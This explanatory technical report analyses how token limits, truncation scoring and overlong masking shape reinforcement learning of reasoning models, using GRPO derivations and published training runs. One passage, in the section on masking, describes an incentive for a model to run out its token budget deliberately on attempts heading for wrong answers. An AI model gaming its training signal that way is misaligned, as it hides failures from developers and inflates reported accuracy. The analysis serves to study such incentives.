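# Generation budgets, truncation and overlong penalties as the horizon in reasoning reinforcement learning

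## What is a horizon, and what sets it when rewards are not discounted?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. OpenAI brought this approach to large language models at scale in 2022 with InstructGPT, where the reward represented human preferences between answers. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a simpler reward, based on an automatic check of whether the final answer to a problem was correct, and the model's mathematical reasoning improved substantially. Models trained this way write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer and are usually called reasoning models.

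The horizon of a decision is the span of future steps whose results can affect the reward for it. In textbook reinforcement learning, a number called the discount factor largely sets that span. Developers of reasoning models nearly always leave this number at 1, where it has no effect, so the horizon of their training runs depends instead on the settings that determine when a response must stop and what happens to it then.

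### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning theory describes a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule that gives the next state, a reward function and a discount factor. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes text generation in these terms. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, a word or piece of a word, which the model picks from a vocabulary that may hold 128,000 tokens. The next state is the old text with the new token added to the end. Adding a token is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the model's sampling. The policy is the model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an episode is one complete response.

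The reward is usually zero at every token but the last. A reward given only at the end of an attempt is called a terminal reward, and it is a single number even when the attempt is ten thousand tokens long. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a rule that compares the final answer with the reference answer and returns 1 if they are equivalent and −1 if they are not.

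### Return, discount factor and effective horizon

The return of an action is the sum of the rewards that follow from it, each shrunk according to its delay. If r_t is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, then

G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

Discounting multiplies a reward one step away by γ and a reward ten steps away by γ¹⁰. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the mathematical reason for doing this. The plain sum of rewards may diverge in an endless interaction, and weights that shrink fast enough keep it finite. These weights also make rewards far in the future count for little.

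The effective horizon measures how quickly the weight on future rewards fades. Leike defines it as the smallest number of steps k such that rewards from k steps ahead onwards carry at most a fraction ε of the total weight. For a constant discount factor γ, this is log ε / log γ, rounded up. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, takes ε to be one half. With γ = 0.95, half of the weight lies within 14 steps and 95 per cent within 59. Hutter also uses a rougher measure, 1/(1 − γ), which gives 20. He writes that an agent with this discount will not plan further than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

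Whether that is far enough depends on the task. Hutter remarks that an effective horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but definitely not for chess, and that every horizon is too short for some task. For text, 14 tokens is roughly one short sentence. With γ = 0.95, the return at the first token of a 300-token response would be 0.95²⁹⁹ times the final reward, or about two ten-millionths of it.

### Why γ = 1 makes the reward indifferent to length

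Put a terminal reward R at the last token, number T, of a response. All the other terms of the sum vanish, and the return of token t is

G_t = γ^(T−t) · R

Setting γ = 1 removes the factor in front of R, so every token has the return R, regardless of its position or the length of the response. The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* gives the example of two correct responses, one of 300 tokens and one of 300,000, and treats them as equally good.

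The basic policy-gradient update also gives every token in a response the same weight. For each token, it takes the change in the model's parameters that would make that token more likely, then adds these changes up over the response and multiplies the total by R. A token that contains the decisive insight therefore gets the same multiplier as a comma. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026) note in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that an objective with a fixed terminal reward depends only on the probability of success, so it does not distinguish early solutions from late ones. To favor early solutions in their own theory, they use a model that gives a reward of 1 for every step from the first correct solution to the end of the budget. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, a solution at token 1,000 has a return of 3,001 and a solution at token 3,000 has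 a return of 1,001.

Response length can still change during training, even though the formula has no per-token penalty. If a model's longer attempts are right more often, training will make long attempts more likely because they are right. Yang and colleagues note that episode length is both an output of the policy and an influence on how training goes.

Published descriptions suggest that γ = 1 is close to universal in language-model training. Yang and colleagues write that nearly all training frameworks for language models use it and that other values have been little explored. They give two citations but no count, though other descriptions agree. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) calls it common in language-model applications, and Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, call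 it standard.

Shen and colleagues add a complication for training systems that have a second network, a critic, which estimates how well an unfinished response is likely to score. Generalized advantage estimation combines the critic's estimates across steps and has its own γ. Several implementations set this γ slightly below 1 to reduce noise in the estimates on long responses, but leave the terminal reward undiscounted. The two settings aren't fully separate, because the formula weights a prediction error n tokens later by (γλ)ⁿ, where λ is a second decay setting. Still, developers adjust this γ to control noise, and methods without a critic don't have it.

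### Why a run has a finite horizon all the same

When γ = 1, something other than discounting has to guarantee an end, and Hutter gives an example of what goes wrong without one. An agent may collect a reward once, at a step of its choosing. The reward at step k is (k − 1)/k, so it is 0 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100, and waiting always increases it. If the agent has a lifetime of m steps, its best plan is to collect at step m. As m grows without limit, the best plan becomes waiting forever, which earns zero. A language model whose chance of being right rose slightly with every further token of reasoning would have the same incentive to keep delaying its answer.

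Shen and colleagues justify γ = 1 by saying that an episode always terminates at the end-of-sequence token, which the model produces to mark its response as complete. This seems too quick, because nothing in the model guarantees that it will ever produce the token. *DAPO* reports that excessively long samples often contain gibberish and repeated words, as one would expect when a model fails to bring its response to an end. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, are more careful. They describe generation as a process of indefinite length, assume that it ends with probability one, and add that in practice a maximum response length enforces this assumption. Wachi and colleagues include the maximum in their model from the start, so their horizon is the token budget.

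That maximum is the generation budget, L, the largest number of tokens a model may produce in one training attempt. Every developer has to set some L because memory and computing time are limited. In *DAPO* it is 20,480 tokens. Hutter's list of discount schemes includes this kind of limit, as a weight of 1 on every step up to some step m and 0 on every step after it. With a constant discount of γ = 0.95, the horizon is always 14 steps ahead of the agent, whereas a budget ends at a fixed token, so the horizon gets closer as the response grows. A *DAPO* response has 20,480 tokens left at the start and only 480 left after token 20,000. Rewards are not discounted before the limit, so a correct answer that finishes on the last permitted token earns as much from the correctness check as one that finishes early.

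(Hutter and Leike write about ideal agents that maximize return by definition. A language model is not such an agent. In its case the horizon marks out which consequences training can reward, and what the model pursues afterwards is a further matter.)

### Natural endings and cutoffs

A response can stop because the model ended it or because the budget ran out, and this difference matters more than it appears to in the formalism. The model ends a response by emitting the end-of-sequence token, which is an action like any other, so training can raise or lower its probability. In a cutoff, the software halts generation at token L, whether the response was making no progress or was one line short of the right answer. The model takes no action to stop there. The state, as Yang and colleagues define it, also doesn't contain the limit. The text so far shows how much the model has written, but not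 how much it may write, unless the prompt mentions the limit. Without such a prompt, the limit can influence the model only through how training treats the responses that reach it.

The usual definitions blur the difference between a response that ends and one that is cut off. *Hista and Numca* (2026) counts a state as terminal if the model has produced the end token or the response has reached maximum length, and attaches the reward to either kind of termination. Han and Hu attach the reward to the end token alone, so on a literal reading a response that hits the limit earns nothing. Both definitions are coherent, but each includes a decision about how to reward an unfinished response, and that decision does not depend on γ. When a critic is available, reinforcement learning has a convention for separating the two cases. As Shen and colleagues describe it, a true end has no further value,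 while a cutoff is assigned the critic's estimate of the reward that the rest of the response would have earned.

### How GRPO turns rewards into an update

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is one of the two algorithms that dominate current practice by Yang and colleagues' account. (The other, Proximal Policy Optimization, relies on a critic.) GRPO does without a critic by comparing a model's attempts with each other. For each prompt the model writes a group of responses, the checker scores them, and each response i receives an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the group:

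A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that the budget is 8,000 tokens, that a correct answer earns 1, and that anything else earns 0. Four attempts at one problem might come out like this:

| Response | Tokens | How it stopped | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | Natural ending, correct | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
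| B | 6,000 | Natural ending, correct | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| C | 900 | Natural ending, wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| D | 8,000 | Cutoff, no answer yet | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation. GRPO then assigns each response's advantage to all of its tokens. The 400 tokens of A and the 6,000 tokens of B all get +1, so the update raises their probabilities. The tokens of C and D get −1, so the update lowers theirs. D's reasoning may have been sound when it hit the limit, but its tokens get the same −1 as those of C, which finished and was wrong.

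A response's advantage depends on how the other responses in its group score. If only A had been right, the mean reward would have been 0.25, and the advantages would have been about +1.73 for A and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. The scale of the reward does not affect the advantages, so the rewards of 1 and −1 in *DAPO* would give the same results as the 1 and 0 used here.

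Length affects these advantages only through D, whose −1 results from a choice. Developers make four such choices, sometimes by accepting a default. They set the token limit, and with a limit of 5,000, B would have reached it too and lost its reward. They decide whether to count truncated responses as failures, as with D here, or leave them out of the training loss. They may add a penalty that lowers a response's reward as it nears the limit, even when its answer is correct. They also choose how to average the loss over tokens. The original GRPO averages within each response and then across the group, so a token of A has fifteen times as much weight in the update as a token of B, although both carry an advantage of +1.

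## What does a hard token limit reward?

The simplest way to handle a response that reaches the token limit is to send it to the checker as it stands. The checker finds no final answer and returns zero, as it did for response D in the table above. This rule affects which ways of reasoning become more likely during training, even though it doesn't score length directly, as a short calculation shows.

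### Finishing more often, or being right more often

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the calculation in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, which describes how the company Skywork AI trained a family of open reasoning models. Take a single prompt, and let the reward r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Training tries to raise the expected reward, J = E[r]. A response longer than the budget L has r = 0 and adds nothing to this average, so only the responses that end in time contribute:

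J = P(length ≤ L) × E[r, given length ≤ L] = p × q

Here p, the completion probability, is the chance that a response ends within the budget, and q, the completed accuracy, is the share of completed responses that are correct. Training can raise J by making the model finish within the budget more often or answer correctly more often when it does.

The objective doesn't favor the second route. For small changes, the gain in J is q times the change in p plus p times the change in q. If completion p is 0.6 and accuracy q is 0.7, one more percentage point of completion adds 0.7 points of reward, and one more point of accuracy adds 0.6. With larger changes, a gain in one factor can outweigh a loss in the other. If p rose from 0.6 to 0.95, q could fall from 0.7 to 0.45 and the reward would still rise from 0.42 to 0.43.

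Suppose a model can use two methods for a certain kind of problem, and its responses are limited to 8,000 tokens. The quick method always finishes within the limit and is right half the time. The thorough method exceeds the limit in half of its attempts, but is right in 90 per cent of those it completes.

| Method | Limit | Completion probability p | Completed accuracy q | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
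| Quick | 8,000 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Thorough | 8,000 | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Quick | 16,000 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Thorough | 16,000 | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |

With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the quick method earns more reward, so training shifts the model towards a method that fails on half the problems. With the same methods and checker but a limit of 16,000 tokens, the thorough method overruns in only 5 per cent of attempts and earns much more reward than the quick one. The two methods earn equal reward when the thorough method finishes with probability 0.5/0.9, or about 56 per cent, so it earns less whenever it overruns in more than 44 per cent of its attempts.

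A hard token limit differs from a per-token penalty because correct responses that finish within the limit receive the same reward at any length. Writing less helps the model only by lowering the risk of exceeding the limit. Lengths vary between attempts, and a method that averages 7,000 tokens may exceed 8,000 quite often, so an 8,000-token limit rewards methods that leave some margin. Once nearly every attempt finishes within the limit, shortening responses further adds little reward.

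### The first stage of Skywork-OR1

When He and colleagues trained Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, they saw both routes. In the first stage they set the limit at 8,000 tokens, and at the start about 40 per cent of responses reached it. Total accuracy on the training problems rose throughout the stage, but accuracy among completed responses fell sharply over the first 100 steps and then rose slowly. The early gain in total accuracy came mainly from a steep drop in the share of truncated responses.

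The model may have learned to rush, but the Skywork curves also fit a change in which problems it finishes. The formula holds for each prompt separately, whereas the published curves average over whole batches. Completed accuracy can therefore fall as the mix of problems among the completed responses changes, even if the model gets no worse at anything. Suppose that half the problems are easy, and that the model always finishes these and gets 90 per cent right. It finishes only 20 per cent of its attempts at the hard half and gets half of those right. Then 40 per cent of all responses are truncated, total accuracy is 50 per cent and completed accuracy is 83 per cent. Now suppose the model finishes 90 per cent of its attempts at the hard problems, with its accuracy on finished attempts unchanged for each kind of problem. Total accuracy rises to 67.5 per cent, while completed accuracy drops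 to 71 per cent because hard problems make up more of the completed responses.

A later test suggests that the model had lost little. He and colleagues gave it problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, with room for 32,000 tokens. Its accuracy was about the same as that of the model they had started from, yet its average response had shrunk from roughly 12,500 tokens to 5,400. Most of the missing text can't have been doing much for accuracy on those problems. The model also kept to its shorter style when it had four times the training limit available, which makes sense if it has no direct view of the limit and has simply learned to write less. (He and colleagues also tried leaving truncated responses out of the loss, decided against it, and raised the limit in later stages.)

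### Shorter answers without a length penalty

*Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the limit's effect on length, which the Skywork run was not designed to do. In research on efficient reasoning, developers add a length penalty to the reward and report shorter answers. Wang, Yu and colleagues had noticed that the shortening might come from the token limit instead, because most of these developers also train with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, on models whose earlier training allowed 16,000 to 24,000.

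Wang and colleagues therefore took DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model, and trained it for 500 steps with ordinary GRPO, a 4,000-token limit and a reward for correctness alone. On five mathematics benchmarks its average response fell from 5,118 tokens to 3,775, while average accuracy went from 52.4 to 53.6 per cent. They compared this with three methods built to shorten reasoning, all trained at the same limit:

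| Training method | Average tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5,118 | 52.4% |
| GRPO with a 4,000-token limit | 3,775 | 53.6% |
| ThinkPrune | 4,004 | 53.4% |
| LAPO | 4,127 | 53.3% |
| L1-Max | 1,828 | 48.0% |

Plain GRPO matched two of the three methods, ThinkPrune and LAPO. The ThinkPrune result is less surprising than the LAPO one, because ThinkPrune itself works by tightening the token limit in steps. Only L1-Max produced much shorter answers. It trains the model to respect a stated maximum length, and it lost more than four points of accuracy. Where earlier work combined a length penalty with a short limit, the limit probably caused a good part of the shortening credited to the penalty.

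The small gain in accuracy is less certain than the drop in length, because it came from two of the five benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues had used one of them, AIME 2024, to choose which checkpoint to report. On the other three, accuracy fell by between 0.1 and 1.5 points. The model was trained only on mathematics problems, but its answers also got shorter on three tests outside mathematics, and its accuracy fell on two of them. The clearest case is GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the average response fell from 4,860 tokens to 1,515 and accuracy fell from 35.7 to 32.5 per cent, apparently because the limit had shortened the answers too much.

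As training went on, accuracy on the mathematics problems fluctuated and then declined. The entropy of the model's output, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell quickly. Wang and colleagues suspect that giving truncated responses a reward of zero caused this. To see how often these zeros are undeserved, they took responses of up to 8,000 tokens from the starting model, cut them at 4,000 and ran the checker again. About 29 per cent of the correct responses now failed, and most of these had lost only the final boxed answer or the closing steps. GRPO would penalize the sound reasoning in these responses, as it did in response D.

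The proposed remedy sets the advantage to zero for the model's most confident steps in a failed response and its least confident steps in a correct one. Average accuracy was 54.5 per cent with both parts and 53.9 per cent without the part that protects steps in failed responses. The difference is in the direction predicted by the proposed explanation, but 0.6 points on one small model is weak evidence.

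### When every attempt runs out of tokens

GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt, so the effect of a limit depends on whether some of those attempts finish. If all of them hit the limit, every advantage is zero, just as when all of them are right. *ExTra* (2026) proves more generally that when the rewards in a group are identical, the part of the gradient that depends on reward vanishes, leaving only any separate penalty that keeps the model close to a reference version of itself.

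When every attempt at a prompt hits the token limit, the update does not push the model toward shorter answers. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, an attempt that would have needed 9,000 and one that would have needed 50,000 both score zero, so the update favors neither. The model can learn to shorten its answers to such a prompt only by generalizing from prompts on which some of its attempts finish.

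Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, call this condition reward starvation and give a formula for how often it occurs. For a single problem with success probability s = p × q and a group of G independent attempts, the chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − s^G − (1 − s)^G

Take groups of eight and a completed accuracy of 80 per cent:

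| Completion probability p | Success probability s | Groups with mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 83% |
| 50% | 40% | 98% |
| 10% | 8% | 49% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 6% |

When one response in a hundred finishes, 94 per cent of the groups are wasted, and they may also weaken the rest of the batch. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that the loss is averaged over all attempts, including those with zero advantage, so if half the attempts have zero advantage, the gradient is half the size it would be without them. In its experiment on agents that act over several turns, lowering the zero-advantage share from about 40 to 28 per cent made the measured gradient 1.16 times larger. Some systems avoid the problem by discarding such groups, as He and colleagues did for Skywork-OR1.

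How common the condition is depends on how tight the limit is. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, trained a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to give shorter answers, with a target of 4,000 tokens and truncation as the only penalty. At the start, nearly half of the prompts had zero reward on all 16 attempts, mainly because they were too long. Later in training, the share of prompts with all 16 attempts correct rose to close to 40 per cent.

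A run that kept all these prompts settled at about 2,000 tokens per response, half the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on easy prompts. That explanation needs qualifying, because a group of 16 correct answers produces no gradient, just like a group of 16 failures. The pressure towards short answers presumably came from the mixed groups, many of which probably contained both finished and overlong attempts. Liu and colleagues then discarded the uniform groups and drew new prompts until the batch was full, a technique they took from *DAPO*. The model then shortened its responses quickly at first and later lengthened them again to use the budget.

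Yang, Ma and colleagues instead put three problems into one response with a shared limit of 8,000 tokens and give partial credit for each correct answer completed before the cutoff. Attempts can then differ in reward even when all are truncated. If four attempts complete zero, one, two and one correct answers, the first scores one-third of a point below the mean, the third scores one-third of a point above it, and the other two score at the mean. In their run with an eight-billion-parameter model, the accuracy reward rose from 0.142 over the first 50 steps to 0.509 over the last 50, while the average response fell from 6,867 tokens to 5,034. The reward again contained no length penalty, but extra reasoning on the first problem increased the expected reward only if it raised the chance of solving that problem by more than it lowered the combined chances of solving the later ones.

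### Variance from length and variance from correctness

In the table above, more groups have mixed rewards when p is 50 per cent than when every response finishes. This is because truncation adds failures on problems that the model usually gets right, so rewards within a group vary more. Liu and colleagues measured this before any training, with 16 responses to each of 512 questions. The average variance of the advantages rose from 0.29 at a limit of 16,000 tokens to 0.30 at 12,000, 0.32 at 8,000 and 0.40 at 4,000.

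Theoretical work on GRPO often treats such variance as good. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) shows that when rewards are either 1 or −1, the total size of the advantages in a group equals the number of attempts times the standard deviation of their rewards. This total is greatest when half the attempts succeed. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, see the extra variance as noise that distorts the update.

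The disagreement goes away when we consider what separates the successes from the failures. Suppose a group contains eight equally sound derivations, and four fail because they exceed the token limit. The reward variance is as large as possible, but the model can learn only to finish sooner. If all eight attempts finish and four are wrong, the advantages are the same size but favor correct reasoning. Variance indicates how strongly a group updates the model, and a tight limit directs more of that update towards shortening responses.

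Liu and colleagues argue that a hard token limit need not reduce accuracy. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of rewards within each group. When they used the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, accuracy on AIME 2024 began to recover after about 100 steps. Under plain GRPO it kept falling and ended about three points lower for a similar number of tokens. Their complete recipe also filters out groups with uniform rewards and loosens the cap on how much an update can raise the probability of unlikely tokens. It shortened responses by more than 70 per cent with no overall loss of accuracy. They conclude that earlier reports of damage from truncation reflected poor optimization rather than the limit itself. Their results show that the damage is avoidable on mathematical benchmarks. In both their study and that of Wang and colleagues, plain GRPO with a limit of about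 4,000 tokens shortened answers and then lost accuracy.

### How much budget does a problem need?

The same 8,000 tokens may be generous for one problem and hopeless for another. Wachi and colleagues build their theory on this ratio. Let T be the number of tokens until the model first reaches a correct solution, and E[T] its average for the model before training. The relative budget is

ξ = L / E[T]

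(They write H for the token budget, which is L here.) With L = 8,000, ξ is 2 for a problem that takes the model 4,000 tokens on average and 0.5 for one that takes 16,000. A single limit therefore gives different values of ξ across the problems in the training set.

The theory distinguishes three regimes:

- **Deficient**, with ξ far below 1. The model rarely solves the problem in time, and the number of attempts that training needs grows out of hand. It rises roughly as the chance of success to the power −3/2, so if that chance falls from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, training needs about a thousand times as many attempts.
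- **Balanced**, with ξ around 1. Successes are common enough to learn from, and attempts still differ a great deal in reward. Each attempt contributes the most here.
- **Ample**, with ξ far above 1. Learning is stable, but the gain per round of training shrinks in proportion to 1/ξ.

Wachi and colleagues tested this on three models with three to four billion parameters. In their results for Llama-3.2-3B on grade-school mathematics, the variance of the reward was close to zero below ξ = 0.8, rose steeply around 1 and levelled off between 1.5 and 1.8. They put the best range at 1.5 to 2.0, which is higher than the 1.0 to 1.4 they had calculated by assuming that solution times follow a gamma distribution. They attribute the gap to the long tail of slow solutions. When they trained two of the models with GRPO at various limits, accuracy was negligible far below ξ = 1, improved sharply near it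 and flattened out beyond about 1.5. The best range is therefore the one that gives the strongest learning signal, and in these experiments a higher limit wasted computation without making the trained model worse.

The exact numbers are hard to apply to an ordinary training run, partly because the theory uses the reward described earlier, which is higher the sooner a solution comes. Under that reward, the model can keep learning even when every attempt succeeds, because the attempts can still earn different rewards. With a plain reward of 1 or 0, the signal disappears once every attempt succeeds. It is strongest when half of them succeed, which happens when L equals the median of T. In the gamma model, the median is 84 per cent of the mean if a solution takes two insights and 97 per cent if it takes ten, so the signal from a plain reward would peak slightly below ξ = 1. Wachi and colleagues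 describe the extension to plain rewards as an open problem.

The theory also counts T as infinite when an attempt never reaches a solution, and it considers only problems where the average T is finite. On these problems, the model would always succeed if it had enough tokens. In terms of the decomposition, the theory studies p and sets q to 1. A real model often finishes within the limit but gives a wrong answer, and a larger budget would not help that attempt.

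The relative budget ξ also changes during training. If a model learns to solve a problem in fewer tokens, E[T] falls, so ξ rises at a fixed limit. Under the gamma assumption, ξ grows by a roughly constant amount per round. The Skywork run moved in the same direction. Its early gains came from finishing more responses within the limit, and its later gains came from accuracy as well.

### Limits that bind and limits that models rarely reach

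A limit affects training more when a larger share of responses reach it. If q stays the same, a model can gain at most a factor of 1/p by finishing every response. This factor gives a rough way to compare runs, including the one in *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small mathematics model with a limit of 3,072 tokens, and the conventional run that Yang, Ma and colleagues used as their baseline.

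| Run | Limit (tokens) | Truncated responses | Most that finishing can add to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, first stage | 8,000 | about 40% at the start | 67% |
| Yang, Liu and colleagues | 3,072 | about 10% at the start | 11% |
| Yang, Ma and colleagues, baseline | 32,000 | under 10% | under 11% |

The lowest token limit does not put the most pressure on answer length. The small model in *PAEC* already wrote short answers, so a limit of 3,072 tokens constrained it about as little as 32,000 constrained the baseline. When 1 per cent of answers are truncated, the possible gain from avoiding truncation is also about 1 per cent, and any larger loss of accuracy outweighs it.

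The truncation rate can understate the effect of a limit once the model has adapted to it. In *PAEC* the share of truncated responses dropped quickly and then stayed low, and Yang, Liu and colleagues describe the limit as an implicit selection pressure against long responses. The rate at the start of training is more informative than the rate at the end, and a comparison run with a longer limit would be better still. An average rate can also hide a concentration on hard problems. If 10 per cent of all responses are truncated, every prompt may lose one response in ten, or a tenth of the prompts may lose all of theirs and drop out of training. For this reason Yang, Ma and colleagues recommend logging the share of groups whose rewards differ, alongside the average reward and the truncation rate.

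A limit can also start to constrain responses partway through a run. When longer attempts are right more often, training lengthens responses, and more of them reach the limit L. Further lengthening then raises accuracy q but lowers the completion rate p, and expected reward stops rising once the percentage loss in p equals the percentage gain in q. Because lengths vary between attempts, the average response at that point can be well short of L.

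## Should a truncated response count as a failure or be left out?

In the runs described so far, a response that hit the token limit usually scored zero, like a wrong answer. Developers can instead leave such responses out of the training loss, so that the update makes their tokens neither more nor less likely. This is usually called overlong filtering, or masking.

Supporters of filtering say truncated responses often don't deserve a zero. *DAPO* argues that penalizing sound reasoning only for its length may confuse the model about which reasoning is valid. In the test by Wang, Yu and colleagues, about 29 per cent of correct responses were penalized this way.

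In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the practitioner kalomaze argues that if truncated responses are left out of the loss, nothing discourages the model from overrunning. Users of the finished model will get its overlong responses too, so a training run that ignores them is optimizing for conditions that users never see. Instead, kalomaze recommends counting truncated responses as failures, lowering the reward for long ones, or fine-tuning the model on shorter examples beforehand.

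### What the update rewards under each rule

A developer who masks truncated responses has to decide whether they still count in the group's mean reward, which is the baseline in GRPO. That makes three possible rules:

- **Zero score.** A truncated response gets a reward of 0 and the same treatment as any other failure.
- **Masked and excluded.** A truncated response gets an advantage of 0, and the group mean covers only the finished responses.
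- **Masked but kept.** A truncated response gets an advantage of 0, but its reward of 0 still counts in the group mean.

The derivation below is the report's own. It covers a single prompt and assumes that the responses come from the current version of the model (on-policy training) and that groups are large enough for their averages to match the true averages. It also assumes constant normalization, so no response gains or loses weight because of its length or the spread of rewards in its group.

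As before, p is the completion probability, q is the completed accuracy, and the expected reward is pq. The gradient of p, written ∇p, is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises p fastest, and ∇q is the gradient of q. Each response's contribution to the update is its advantage times the direction that would make that response more likely. If all responses of one kind get an advantage of 1 and the rest get 0, the average update is the gradient of the probability of that kind. Giving an advantage of 1 to only the finished responses therefore produces ∇p, and giving it to only the correct responses produces ∇(pq), which is p∇q + q∇p by the product rule. Giving every response the same advantage produces an average update of zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1.

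Under a zero score, every response has the advantage R − pq, where R is its reward. The constant pq has no effect on average, which leaves

∇(pq) = p∇q + q∇p

With masking and exclusion, finished responses have the advantage R − q and truncated ones have 0. The baseline now applies only to finished responses, so it no longer cancels and subtracts q∇p:

∇(pq) − q∇p = p∇q

With masking and a kept baseline, finished responses have the advantage R − pq and truncated ones have 0. This time the baseline subtracts pq∇p:

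∇(pq) − pq∇p = p∇q + q(1 − p)∇p

For example, if p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, three of ten attempts finish with the right answer, three finish with a wrong one and four hit the limit.

| Rule | Advantage if correct | Advantage if finished and wrong | Advantage if truncated | Weight on accuracy (∇q) | Weight on finishing (∇p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero score | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Masked and excluded | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
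| Masked but kept | +0.7 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The weight on finishing is the average advantage of the finished responses minus that of the truncated ones. Under a zero score these averages are +0.2 and −0.3, so the weight is 0.5. Keeping truncated responses only in the baseline preserves the +0.2, because finished responses still score higher on average than a group mean that includes the zeros. In general, this preserves a fraction 1 − p of the zero-score weight, which shrinks as the model learns to finish and p rises. The fraction is 40 per cent at p = 0.6 and 5 per cent at p = 0.95.

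(Standard GRPO breaks the third assumption by dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. For a single prompt this rescales all the advantages by the same factor, so the ratio between the two weights stays the same.)

kalomaze's remark about the absence of pressure is therefore exactly right for the excluded version and too strong for the kept one. The post reads *DAPO* as using the kept version and counts this as a further fault, since the baseline includes samples that the loss then ignores. It is true that neither masked update follows the gradient of the expected reward. But the mismatch kalomaze complains about is also the reason why the kept version still encourages the model to finish.

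### What masking changes, and the horizon it leaves in place

A weight of zero on finishing doesn't mean that p stays where it is. The same parameters affect both p and q, and a change that raises accuracy among finished responses may lower the chance of finishing. Take the quick method (p = 1, q = 0.5) and the thorough one (p = 0.5, q = 0.9) from the previous section, with the limit at 8,000 tokens, and suppose the model uses each for half of its attempts:

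| Rule | Average advantage, quick method | Average advantage, thorough method | Training shifts the model towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero score | +0.025 | −0.025 | Quick |
| Masked and excluded | −0.133 | +0.133 | Thorough |
| Masked but kept | +0.025 | +0.213 | Thorough |

Both masked rules favor the thorough method, even though it earns less reward at this limit. If training under the excluded rule continued until the model used only the thorough method, the share of truncated responses would rise from 25 to 50 per cent, completed accuracy would rise from 63 to 90 per cent and total accuracy would fall from 47.5 to 45 per cent. That would be a bad outcome for someone who has to deploy the model with 8,000 tokens, but a developer who later raises the limit to 16,000 would want the model to prefer the thorough method.

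A model can also raise its completed accuracy by writing until it hits the limit whenever it is likely to be wrong. The excluded rule creates an incentive to do this, because an attempt heading for a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5 if it finishes and 0 if it is truncated. The kept rule creates the same incentive, with −0.3 in place of −0.5. A zero score removes it, because truncated and wrong responses have the same advantage.

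The horizon stays at the token limit whether truncated responses are scored zero or masked. Suppose a response would have reached the right answer at token 9,000, but the limit stops it at 8,000. Its advantage is −0.3 under a zero score and 0 under either form of masking, so masking removes the penalty for overrunning but doesn't reward a success beyond the limit. More generally, two models that behave identically up to token 8,000 and differently afterwards receive the same updates under all three rules, because training never generates the later tokens.

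Masking also doesn't help when every attempt at a prompt hits the limit, which Yang, Ma and colleagues call reward starvation, because all the advantages are zero under either rule. When only some attempts finish, fewer groups carry information under masking than under a zero score, because the finished responses must include both a right and a wrong answer. With groups of eight, 80 per cent accuracy among finished responses and a 50 per cent chance of finishing, 56 per cent of groups carry information under masking, compared with 98 per cent under a zero score. With a 10 per cent chance of finishing, the figures are 7 and 49 per cent.

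### The three rules in the Skywork ablation

He and colleagues compared all three rules while developing Skywork-OR1. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, sampling 16 responses per prompt and limiting each to 8,000 tokens. They hoped masking would teach the model to reason better within the limit rather than merely to shorten its responses. About 40 per cent of responses hit this limit at the start of the main run, so the choice of rule affected a large part of the data.

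| Rule | Share truncated | Total training accuracy | Accuracy of finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero score | Fell | Rose | Fell sharply at first |
| Masked and excluded | Rose steadily | Fell | Rose |
| Masked but kept | Between the other two | Rose | Fell sharply at first |

The order matches the derived weights on finishing of 0.5, 0 and 0.2, but only qualitatively, because the run departs from the assumptions. For example, it made two updates per batch and normalized the rewards within each group. Excluding truncated responses still gave the same pattern as the two-method example, where finished responses get better while the model as a whole gets worse.

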